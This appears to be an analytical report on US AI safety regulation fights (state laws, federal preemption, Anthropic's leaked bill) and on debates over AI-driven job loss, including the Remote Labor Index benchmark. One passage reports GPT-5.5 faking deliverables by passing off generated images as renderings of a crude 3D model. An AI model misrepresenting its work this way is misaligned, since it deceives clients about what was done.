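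*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) supports Abiri's general point with a mathematical model. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard, one company builds a general-purpose AI system, and a second company adapts it for a particular field. Suitable standards for both companies make the product safer and improve its performance compared with no regulation, because they commit each company to doing its share. Weak standards for the second company alone can make the product less safe. The model contains no data from real companies, so it proves only that safety and performance need not conflict.

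The assumption about security looks weaker than it did in 2025. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If the agencies are right, faster American releases also speed up Chinese development, and requiring companies to guard against copying would help preserve the American lead.

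The Trump administration itself has found security reasons for oversight. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the government's AI Safety Institute and promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that, less than a year later, the administration assigned the renamed body to review new models.

Supporters of the China argument rightly reply that an American law does not bind China. If China built dangerous AI anyway, the United States would give up its lead by holding back, and the danger would remain. Abiri answers that when both governments reason this way, both end up with unsafe systems. A treaty could solve the problem, but only if each side could check that the other was complying. Even without a treaty, some safeguards are worth having, because an American system that escaped control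 would do damage in America whatever China did.

China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, largely to control political content. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes Rijul Gupta, an American AI executive who warned senators against copying China's "state-driven approach", which he said does serious harm. If Chinese rules are that heavy, lighter American rules would not necessarily put American companies behind.

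### Companies that warn of danger and of China

Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that AI could be catastrophic, and both use the China argument. These positions are consistent, since the more dangerous a technology is, the more it matters who controls it. But the companies have drawn different conclusions from the China argument. In a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued for stricter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. On this view, slowing China down would give American companies time to be careful.

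In its 2025 submission to the government, OpenAI used the rivalry with China to argue for light regulation and asked for protection from state AI laws. By September 2026 the company supported mandatory national safety requirements, although China had not fallen further behind.

Each company's conclusion suits its own interests. Export controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Anthropic loses no chip sales because of them. Nvidia, which would lose chip sales, has opposed the controls. Outsiders can check both companies' claims about chips and costs.

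### Fifty state laws

A developer usually sells the same AI model throughout the country. If states set different requirements, the developer has to meet all of them or stop selling in some states, so the strictest large state could set policy for the whole country. Start-ups may not be able to afford the lawyers that large companies can. In March 2026, the White House added a constitutional argument. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports the White House's view that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security.

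The number of state AI laws grew from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024, according to a count cited in *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026). But few of these laws regulate how developers build advanced models. Many cover narrower matters, such as fake political videos or a state's own use of AI.

New York's RAISE Act, whose co-sponsor Alex Bores became a target of Leading the Future's spending, is one of the few state laws that cover advanced models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that build the most advanced models. They must publish their safety protocols and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek fines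 of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish safety plans, but it gives them 15 days to report most incidents. Complying with both states' laws is inconvenient but manageable, because a company that meets New York's deadline also meets California's in those cases and can use much the same safety plan in both states.

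*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest proposals had failed and that more modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did, had become law. The RAISE Act followed this pattern. The legislature first passed a version that would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a milder one.

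Advocates of a national law can reply that the next state might be stricter, and that courts in different states could interpret similar words differently. They also have a good example in California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) points out that the law has no size threshold, so it covers start-ups as well as the largest companies. These are reasonable arguments for a national standard, but they don't settle how strict it should be, since a strong federal law would end the patchwork just as well as a weak one.

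In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes a scholarly case against special AI laws at any level of government. Dickinson argues that lawmakers cannot foresee how technology will develop, that large companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, and that early rules can lock in early designs. Courts can instead apply existing laws on fraud, negligence and contracts to new cases. This works well for harms that a court can identify and a company can pay for, but badly for a disaster too large for any company to compensate for, because the main purpose of a rule is then to prevent the harm.

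### What a federal law would override

Preemption is a federal law's power to override state laws on the same matter. Congress can set a minimum that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage, or a single standard that they may not exceed. It can also bar states from regulating while making no rules of its own. Preemption is central to the fight over AI regulation because only states, not Congress, have passed binding safety laws. A company that defeats one state law still faces the others, but a single act of Congress could override them all.

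Opponents of state AI laws first tried to block them without a federal replacement. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate then rejected. Late that year, the ban's supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Senator Brian Schatz promised that Democrats would block the bill if they did, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*. Republicans dropped preemption from the bill, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports. President Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration still needed Congress because an executive order cannot repeal a state's law.

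By 2026, supporters of preemption were offering federal safety rules in exchange for it. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

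The draft would leave states free to regulate how people use AI. *US Federal*, an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, says that state laws on companion chatbots and generally applicable laws would survive, but that three state laws on developers of the most advanced models might not. Those are presumably the laws of New York, California and Illinois, where the legislature had just passed a safety bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Trahan's office says the draft would also override AB 2013 and part of another California law, which requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. A federal agency would write voluntary standards to replace the watermarking rule.

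If Congress stopped states from regulating developers and imposed only weak duties of its own, most of the remaining rules would fall on businesses that adapt or use the models. A similar arrangement reduced safety in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

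In July, Obernolte, Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Obernolte said that, besides improving safety, it would give developers clear rules and keep the United States "the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

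By September, Senate negotiators were considering a tougher draft bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Members of Congress had already introduced dozens of other AI bills, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

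### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

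Both criticisms have merit. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, some will prefer lenient ones, and licensing would at least let the government remove the worst. "Imminent" is also a hard standard to meet for an unreleased model. Aviation regulators, whom Amodei used as his example, can ground an aircraft first and resolve disputes afterwards. Still, requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for a government to block a model out of political spite. Anthropic has reason to worry about that, because White House officials have publicly attacked it.

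The bill would also have overridden some state laws. That conflicted with the position of Public First Action, a group Anthropic helps to fund, which wants states to keep their power to regulate AI. Anthropic said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A narrower clause might resolve the conflict. Still, outsiders could judge the proposed terms only because someone leaked them, and the episode shows that a company can publicly support safety legislation while privately proposing terms that suit it.

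### Industry arguments in official records

Researchers have looked for industry's arguments in hearings, written comments and government reports. Such records can show who had access to officials and which ideas they shared, but rarely prove influence. A senator may repeat a company's argument because a witness persuaded them, they had already heard it elsewhere, or it is correct. Proving influence would require evidence of what the senator thought beforehand, or a comparison with similar senators who never heard the argument.

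Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages from about 15 hours of testimony by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it to protect American values.

The clearest example concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer, but added that current systems could not do so. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed "curing cancer" among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification.

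Other examples are less convincing. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally did not testify until the third, so Booker cannot have taken it from Dally's testimony. Senator Chris Coons also raised the Chinese Communist Party's values at the first hearing. Both senators may have picked up these ideas from industry earlier, but the transcripts do not show it. Leach also coded the testimony alone, and gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another.

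Written comments to federal agencies provide a larger record. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI to find out whether companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, a tactic known as information capture. They used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited, checked the results against hand-labelled documents, and compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

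Businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Trade associations also cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Because trade associations often represent the same businesses, companies' own comments understate how well industry argues its case in writing.

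Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone offer little support for the theory of information capture. They also describe civil society groups as "honest brokers" who keep many options open, and businesses as advocates of particular policies. That description goes beyond their data, which do not record what each comment asked for, and a group can cite many sources that all favour its own side. The study also excluded more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, so it provides little information about the evidence ordinary people offer.

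The researchers also could not measure any effect on regulators, because many of the proposals had not led to rules. They cite earlier research that found agencies responded to well-resourced commenters, especially businesses. But they also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of the time when agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text. Officials often mention a comment only to show a court that they considered it.

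Migineishvili and colleagues examined reports from 18 state committees on AI. For each of nine areas, such as health or education, they gave each report up to two points for its discussion of benefits and up to two for risks. Benefits scored higher overall. For example, the reports earned 83% of the possible points for benefits in government services and 58% for risks, and none mentioned any risk in agriculture.

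The researchers also compared the reports with academic literature on AI risk. Nearly half of the academic documents discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, but none of the state reports did. The comparison is lopsided, as they acknowledge, because they chose academic documents that set out to classify risks, while 11 of the 18 committees had economic growth as one of their aims.

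Industry was well represented on at least some committees. Of the 35 outside advisers to New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. This might explain the emphasis on benefits, as might the committees' instructions. Comparing committees with many and few industry advisers would help separate these explanations. The reports were also a poor guide to the legislation that followed. California and Illinois both produced reports in the sample, and their legislatures later passed safety bills for the most advanced models.

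*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use the language of safety to resist oversight. It distinguishes technologies that help a company avoid existing laws from those that help it shape future ones. Encryption can help a company avoid existing laws, since a company that cannot read its users' messages has less to hand over to investigators. Safety evaluations can help companies shape future laws, because lawmakers come to rely on the expertise of the companies that design the tests, which can then propose voluntary commitments in place of binding rules.

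One of their examples is Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor later vetoed. Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of the science of evaluating AI was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* also criticizes much of the industry for fighting the bill even though it covered only a very narrow class of models.

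Yew and Judge do not claim that safety evaluations are useless or that companies adopt them in bad faith. They interpret selected examples, so they cannot say how often safety language weakens a law. A company that says the science is immature may also be sincere, but the argument becomes suspicious if the company keeps making it as the science improves. By that standard, Anthropic did better than its critics might have expected, since by June 2026 Amodei was asking for mandatory testing. The leaked bill then showed that "mandatory testing" still leaves much room for disagreement.

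## How forecasts of mass job loss are answered

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has published two of the industry's fullest replies to forecasts of mass job loss. Marc Andreessen made the case in a 2023 essay, and David George, a general partner at the firm, updated it in May 2026 in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, which calls the prediction of permanent mass unemployment "bad economics and worse history". Neither man denies that machines replace workers, but both argue that other, usually better-paid work takes the place of what is lost.

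### The lump-of-labour fallacy

Both essays accuse pessimists of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do is lost to people. George gives the example of the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted almost a century ago that automation would lead to a 15-hour working week. Machines did save a lot of labour, but people mostly used the time to produce other things they wanted.

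In his a16z essay, Andreessen argues that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". He says that when a new machine lets businesses produce the same goods with less labour, prices fall. Customers spend the money they save on other things, so businesses hire people to supply those things. He adds that wages rise too, because technology makes workers more productive and employers pay them according to their marginal productivity, meaning what one more worker adds to output.

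George adds that cheaper output can raise demand for the same product. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam worth using for more purposes. George expects the same to happen with thinking. He agrees with the pessimists that the price of thinking is collapsing, but considers it absurd to suppose that people already have all they want when so much remains to be done in robotics, space and biotechnology.

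He concedes more than his title suggests. He says AI will eliminate some tasks, shrink some occupations and be an "existential threat" to some jobs. He expects "painful transitions" and supports retraining. In his footnotes, he admits that nobody needs an unlimited number of phones or cars, however cheap they become, and that expectations about AI's effect on employment, though mostly neutral, lean towards losses. He also accepts that the payroll studies he cites, though generally reassuring, found an exception in entry-level jobs that are highly exposed to AI. He rejects the forecast of unemployment that is both permanent and economy-wide.

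### A worked example

Suppose AI lets every worker in an industry produce 50% more and costs nothing to use, and competition therefore lowers prices to two thirds of their old level. The industry will then need more or fewer workers depending on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. After the price falls, people spend the same total amount on the product if *e* is 1, less if it is below 1, and more if it is above 1.

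If demand has a constant elasticity *e*, customers buy 1.5 to the power *e* times as much as before. Each worker makes 1.5 times as much, so employment is 1.5 to the power (*e* − 1) times its old level.

| Price elasticity (*e*) | Output (100 before) | Workers (100 before) | Total spending on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 122 | 82 | Falls by 18% |
| 1 | 150 | 100 | Stays the same |
| 2 | 225 | 150 | Rises by 50% |

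When *e* is 0.5, about 18 workers lose their jobs, and customers have 18% of their old spending left for other goods. Suppose each job in other industries takes as much spending to support as a job in this one did. If people do all the new work, that money creates about 18 jobs, and employment returns to 100. Everyone also gets cheaper goods. This is Andreessen's argument, and it is correct on these assumptions.

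If machines do half the new work and their owners collect half the money, the freed spending creates only about nine jobs. The other nine people remain out of work unless they accept lower pay. The machines' owners spend their income too, but this only replaces what the nine spent from their wages.

When *e* is 2, the industry hires 50 more people. But if customers' incomes have not changed, they must spend less on other things to spend more on the industry's product, which eliminates about 50 jobs in other industries. A hiring boom in one occupation is therefore weak evidence that AI is adding jobs overall. George points to rising demand for software developers, though he says it is "probably too soon to tell" whether AI is the cause.

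In this example, 18 people can lose their jobs even though AI only makes each worker more productive, which economists call augmentation, and doesn't fully replace anyone. George is reassured that executives on earnings calls mention augmentation about eight times as often as substitution. Executives have an obvious reason to prefer the friendlier word, but even if they mean it, a company may need fewer staff when each person gets more done.

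The assumption that prices fall in step is also generous. If the AI supplier charged so much that prices did not fall at all, customers would buy the same amount as before, and 67 workers could produce it whatever the elasticity. Andreessen expects AI companies to compete "furiously", which would prevent this. If he is right, customers will receive most of the gain.

The example supports the essays' claim that the amount of work is not fixed. It doesn't show whether people will do the new work, what it will pay or how quickly they can move into it.

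### Farms, factories, spreadsheets and travel agents

George answers these forecasts with history. In the early 20th century, about a third of American workers were in farming. By 2017 the share was about 2%, although farm output had almost tripled. Demand for food grew too slowly to save farm jobs, so this case resembles the low-elasticity row of the table, and the new jobs came from factories, offices and hospitals. Much of the shift happened as farmers' children chose other work, which is possible only when a change takes decades.

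Electricity also spread slowly. Only 5% of American factories used it to power their machines at the start of the 20th century, according to George, and it didn't supply almost 80% of manufacturing power until 1930. Factory owners had to replace shafts and belts with individual motors and reorganise the work around them. Businesses also have to reorganise to use AI well, which supports the expectation of a slow transition. But offices can use AI through the computers and internet connections they already have.

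George contradicts himself about spreadsheets. He writes that they led to an "explosion of bookkeepers", then that the United States lost about one million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. His figures instead support the claim that one occupation shrank while a related one grew by more, though they don't show how many of the bookkeepers became analysts.

The travel agent example comes from Ernie Tedeschi, an economist at the payments company Stripe. American travel agencies employ about half as many people as in 2000, and average weekly earnings in the remaining jobs rose from 87% of the overall average to 99% by 2025. George says the agents who left "found work elsewhere in the economy", and notes that the share of people with jobs is about the same as in 2000, after adjusting for age. But travel agents are such a small part of the workforce that this share would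 barely change if none of them had ever worked again. Average earnings could also have risen partly because lower-paid agents left. To find out what happened to the people who left, researchers would have to follow them individually. Economists who have done this after mass layoffs have often found earnings losses that lasted for years.

These examples are still good evidence against the idea that an economy runs out of work when machines take over a major occupation. Some of the most recent pessimism was also wrong. Andreessen recalls fears of outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, and says that by late 2019 the world had "more jobs at higher wages than ever in history". The world also had more people than ever, so the number of jobs is a poor test. But unemployment in the United States, which the financial crisis had pushed to 10% in 2009, had fallen to about 3.5% by then.

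### Displacement and reinstatement

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains why automation sometimes helps workers and sometimes harms them. It treats production as a set of tasks divided between people and machines. When machines take over a task, a displacement effect reduces the share of income that goes to workers. But automation also increases productivity, which creates demand for other work, so total demand for labour may rise or fall.

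Automation that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces is worse for them as a group than automation that is much cheaper, because it displaces just as many people but leaves customers little extra to spend. Suppose a worker costs $100 a day. If a machine that does the same job costs $95, the business saves $5, enough to pay for a twentieth of a job elsewhere. If the machine costs $10, the saving pays for nine tenths of a job. In both cases, building the machine also employs people.

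Acemoglu and Restrepo also describe a reinstatement effect, in which technology creates new tasks for people to do. This always raises workers' share of income and the demand for their labour. George makes a similar argument about "jobs we haven't even conceived of yet". His example is cloud migration (moving a company's computer systems onto rented servers), work that hardly anyone could have predicted in 2000.

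Reinstatement, the process that replaces lost work, has been common in history, but its strength varies. Acemoglu and Restrepo used American industry data to estimate each effect separately and found that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades than before. They attributed this to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Their estimates predate today's AI, so they cannot show whether it will raise or lower employment. They are evidence against Andreessen's "never will", though, because reinstatement had already weakened once without breaking any law of economics.

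### Comparative advantage and pay

A common reply to the fear that AI will do everything better than people is that AI does not have time to do everything. Under the principle of comparative advantage, who should do a task depends on how much each party gives up by doing it, so people can have useful work even if machines are better at every task.

Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing to do $1,000 worth of engineering or answer $50 worth of letters. A clerk can answer $20 worth of letters in an hour and cannot do engineering. The AI is better at both tasks, but its owner earns $950 less for each hour it spends on letters instead of engineering, so the clerk keeps the job of answering letters.

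Comparative advantage protects the clerk only while computing is scarce. Once there is more than enough for all the engineering anyone wants, the spare hours go to answering letters. If an hour of computing costs $1 by then and answers as many letters as two and a half clerks do in an hour, nobody will pay a clerk more than 40 cents an hour. The clerk still has a comparative advantage in letters but can no longer live on the wage. Similarly, when engines became cheap, owners stopped keeping horses whose work was worth less than their feed. Unlike horses, people can own machines and vote for benefits, so they could share in the new wealth, but not necessarily through wages.

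For now, the cost of the best AI gives workers some protection from job loss. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are not valuable enough to justify paying for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. But this protection is shrinking, since Anthropic charges 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

Andreessen's claim about wages has a related weakness. He is right that employers pay for what an extra worker adds, but that amount can fall while output per worker rises. If AI translated all the documents at a translation agency and one person checked them, output per worker would be very high. But a second checker would add almost nothing, so the agency would have no reason to pay much for one.

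*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that people might keep an advantage in physical work and in work whose results are hard to measure as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to match people at most intellectual work. It expects both areas to shrink as AI gets better at measuring things. People also keep some value as the final checkers of AI's output, because somebody has to answer for its mistakes. They may keep an advantage longest in situations so new that nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes, though even this advantage is "strictly provisional". These conclusions are theoretical and undated, and a provisional advantage that lasted 50 years would cover the remaining careers of most people now at work.

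Economists remain divided. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, quotes Anton Korinek as saying that if the effort to build AGI succeeds, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy". David Autor thinks AI could help restore middle-class jobs by letting less specialised workers do more skilled work, but he says this "is not a forecast". Most academic economists in the survey evidence Lichtenberg mentions expect only modest departures from past trends, but accept that much faster AI progress could cause severe disruption.

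### Whether AI can follow people into new jobs

George says anyone who thinks this time will be different must offer more than "frantic handwaving". *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offers a serious argument that it could be. The electronic calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but it could not do the jobs they retrained for, because it could only do arithmetic. AI developers are trying to build systems with general cognitive skills, which could take on new jobs as they appeared. The as yet unimagined jobs that George expects might then appear without many people being hired to do them.

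Andreessen anticipated this objection. He writes that if machines replaced all existing human labour, prices would drop to "virtually zero", spending power would soar, and entrepreneurs would start new industries that employed people and AI as fast as they could. If AI took those jobs as well, the cycle would repeat. He is probably right that goods would be plentiful, but he assumes that entrepreneurs would still hire people when AI could do the new work for less, which is the point in dispute.

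Andreessen separately addresses the worry that AI's owners would keep all the gains. He argues that sellers make the most money by reaching the largest market, so they will lower prices until everybody can afford the product. This is a good reason to expect cheap AI, but people would still have to pay rent, and Andreessen himself names housing as a part of the economy where technology has done little to lower prices. George says that even if a few people became fantastically rich, they would create jobs by spending their money on services. That depends on the rich continuing to want service from people, and for some things they might well.

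The Remote Labor Index measures how close AI has come to doing existing freelance jobs. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 freelance projects, most of them from workers on the online marketplace Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work without help. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The agent's score is the share of projects that pass.

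| Date | Best agent | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

In October 2025 the agents often failed in basic ways. Almost 18% of their submissions had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes some failures nine months later that were harder to spot. When asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a crude model and used an image generator to fake the pictures.

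The Center, a safety group, built the index with Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Both might benefit from impressive scores, but it is reassuring that they rejected an automated judge that would have given GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%. They found it far too lenient and kept the human judges' score of 6.3%.

Better test conditions explain part of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the first agents had only one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI to criticise their drafts. The latest jump looks more like an improvement in the models themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, about half of Fable 5.2's score or less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable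 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks the gain alone establishes that the model can do work that AI previously could not.

How much a given score matters for freelancers still depends on cost. In July the Center let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. Only 15.8% of its results passed, so if it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950. The professionals had charged $633 on average. With the same spending and a success rate of 41.3%, each acceptable result would cost about $360. A client would also have to pay someone to check which results were acceptable.

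The index covers only part of remote work. It leaves out projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client, and everything that requires a physical presence. Judges must be able to see or hear the result, so the index contains a lot of design and multimedia. The instructions are complete from the start, whereas real clients often work out what they want along the way. For these reasons, Brand and Burnham say that even very high scores would not mean that AI could replace whole professions. They expect workers to spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking. As in the worked example, this kind of augmentation may mean more jobs or fewer.

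Two assessments from November 2026 agree that completing projects is different from holding a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI for work on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

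The index cannot directly test the argument about new jobs, because it includes only projects that people have already done. But it does undermine some reasons for expecting AI to stay confined to small tasks. The Center found that agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer. The same general-purpose model also handles animation, floor plans and data analysis, which makes AI look much less like a calculator.

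The rapid rise in the index's top score also weakens arguments from the recent past. Ben Horowitz, the firm's other founder, has said that AI has been advancing since at least 2012 without destroying jobs on a large scale, according to Lichtenberg. That was a fair observation about image-recognition systems, but they could not have completed any of the index's projects. In May 2026, Lichtenberg cited the index's 2.5% score as evidence for people who expect slow change. Six months later, the top score was more than 16 times as high. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a race between the growth of AI's abilities and the growth of the areas in which people have a comparative advantage. The index measures only the growth of AI's abilities.

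### "All jobs" and "many jobs, quickly"

George mainly argues against the claim that AI will make human work permanently worthless. He attributes it to "doomers" without naming any. Some people hold a version of it, including Korinek, whose version depends on AGI. But Dario Amodei's best-known forecast is that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which is compatible with most of what George says. An economy could lose those jobs within a few years, go through one of George's "painful transitions" and have plenty of new work a generation later.

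The faster an occupation shrinks, the less of the decline retirement can absorb. If careers last 40 years and an occupation's workers are spread evenly by age, about one in 40 retires each year. The occupation can then shrink by half in 20 years without layoffs, as long as employers hire nobody new. Over five years, only about 12 or 13 of every 100 workers retire, so to shrink by half in that time, the occupation has to lose another 37 or 38 mid-career. Some of them would have changed jobs anyway, but many would be looking for work at the same time, competing with young people who can no longer enter the occupation.

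Forecasters of mass job loss are mistaken when they treat every task AI can do as a job that will disappear. A score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index does not mean that 41.3% of freelancers will lose their livelihoods, because clients may order more work when the price falls and may still want to discuss the work with a person.

Averages and totals can also hide what happens to workers who lose their jobs. George reports what happened to the average pay of travel agents who kept their jobs and to the national employment rate, but neither figure describes the agents who left. He argues similarly about the present, citing studies that find little effect on total employment and adding that data-centre construction is creating work for skilled trades. A new job for an electrician offsets a medical transcriptionist's lost job in the national total, but the transcriptionist would need years of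 training to do the new job.

Average gains can hide large losses for some workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model with separate groups of workers, including some whom AI can replace and some whose work it makes more valuable. As AI improves, wages rise throughout for workers whose work becomes more valuable. Wages for those it can replace fall during the transition, both in absolute terms and relative to everyone else's, and start to rise again only once the transition is over. The model gives no estimate of how many years the transition lasts.

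Lichtenberg points out that underestimating job losses would do more harm than overestimating them. If governments rely on optimistic forecasts that turn out to be wrong, millions of people could lose their jobs without a support system built to cope. If governments overestimate the losses, taxpayers would fund retraining schemes and unemployment insurance that fewer people needed than expected. That would waste money, but much less than heavy restrictions on AI might, so the difference in harm is a stronger argument for preparing to help workers than for slowing the technology down.

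George could accept that much, since he already supports retraining. In the model, however, the wage gap between the two groups does not depend on how many workers are in each. Retraining would therefore raise the pay of workers who switched, but it would not narrow the gap for those who did not.

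## AI companies that predict job losses, and employers that credit AI for layoffs

Some of the best-known forecasts of mass job loss come from people who sell AI. These forecasts can help them sell it, because software that can do an employee's work is worth a lot to the employer. Employers also have a reason to attribute layoffs to AI, since modernisation sounds better than poor sales.

### What the executives forecast

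In May 2025, Axios reported Dario Amodei's view that AI could "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The quoted words are the reporters' summary of an interview, but Amodei has since repeated the main points. The five-year period ends in May 2030, so the forecast has not failed. In September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang listed a similar forecast among the doomers' mistakes, but he gave its timeframe as months.

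The forecast will be hard to check even in 2030, because no official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs and "could" is compatible with any outcome. Unemployment is easier to check. It was 4.1% in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), a repost of a story from The Hill. In an American labour force of roughly 170 million people, a rate of even 10% would mean about ten million more unemployed.

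Amodei has also changed his wording. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026, he predicted that AI would disrupt half of these jobs, again within one to five years. A disrupted job may still exist, and the new five-year period would end in January 2031. He explained the range by saying that AI able to do most or all jobs would probably arrive in much less than five years, but many businesses would be slow to adopt it.

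In the same essay he argued that AI is advancing "from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top", so it might displace less able workers in many occupations at once, and retraining would do little for them. He also pointed out that developers identify what each model does badly and train the next one on those tasks, so the part of a job left to people keeps shrinking.

That last point conflicts with a more optimistic theory he put forward four months later, on stage with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported Amodei as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. He added that AI's speed could still cause "big disruption". The theory holds only while AI cannot do the remaining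 10%, and in January he had written that developers often close such gaps within months. By June, Amodei was again warning of "significant enduring job loss".

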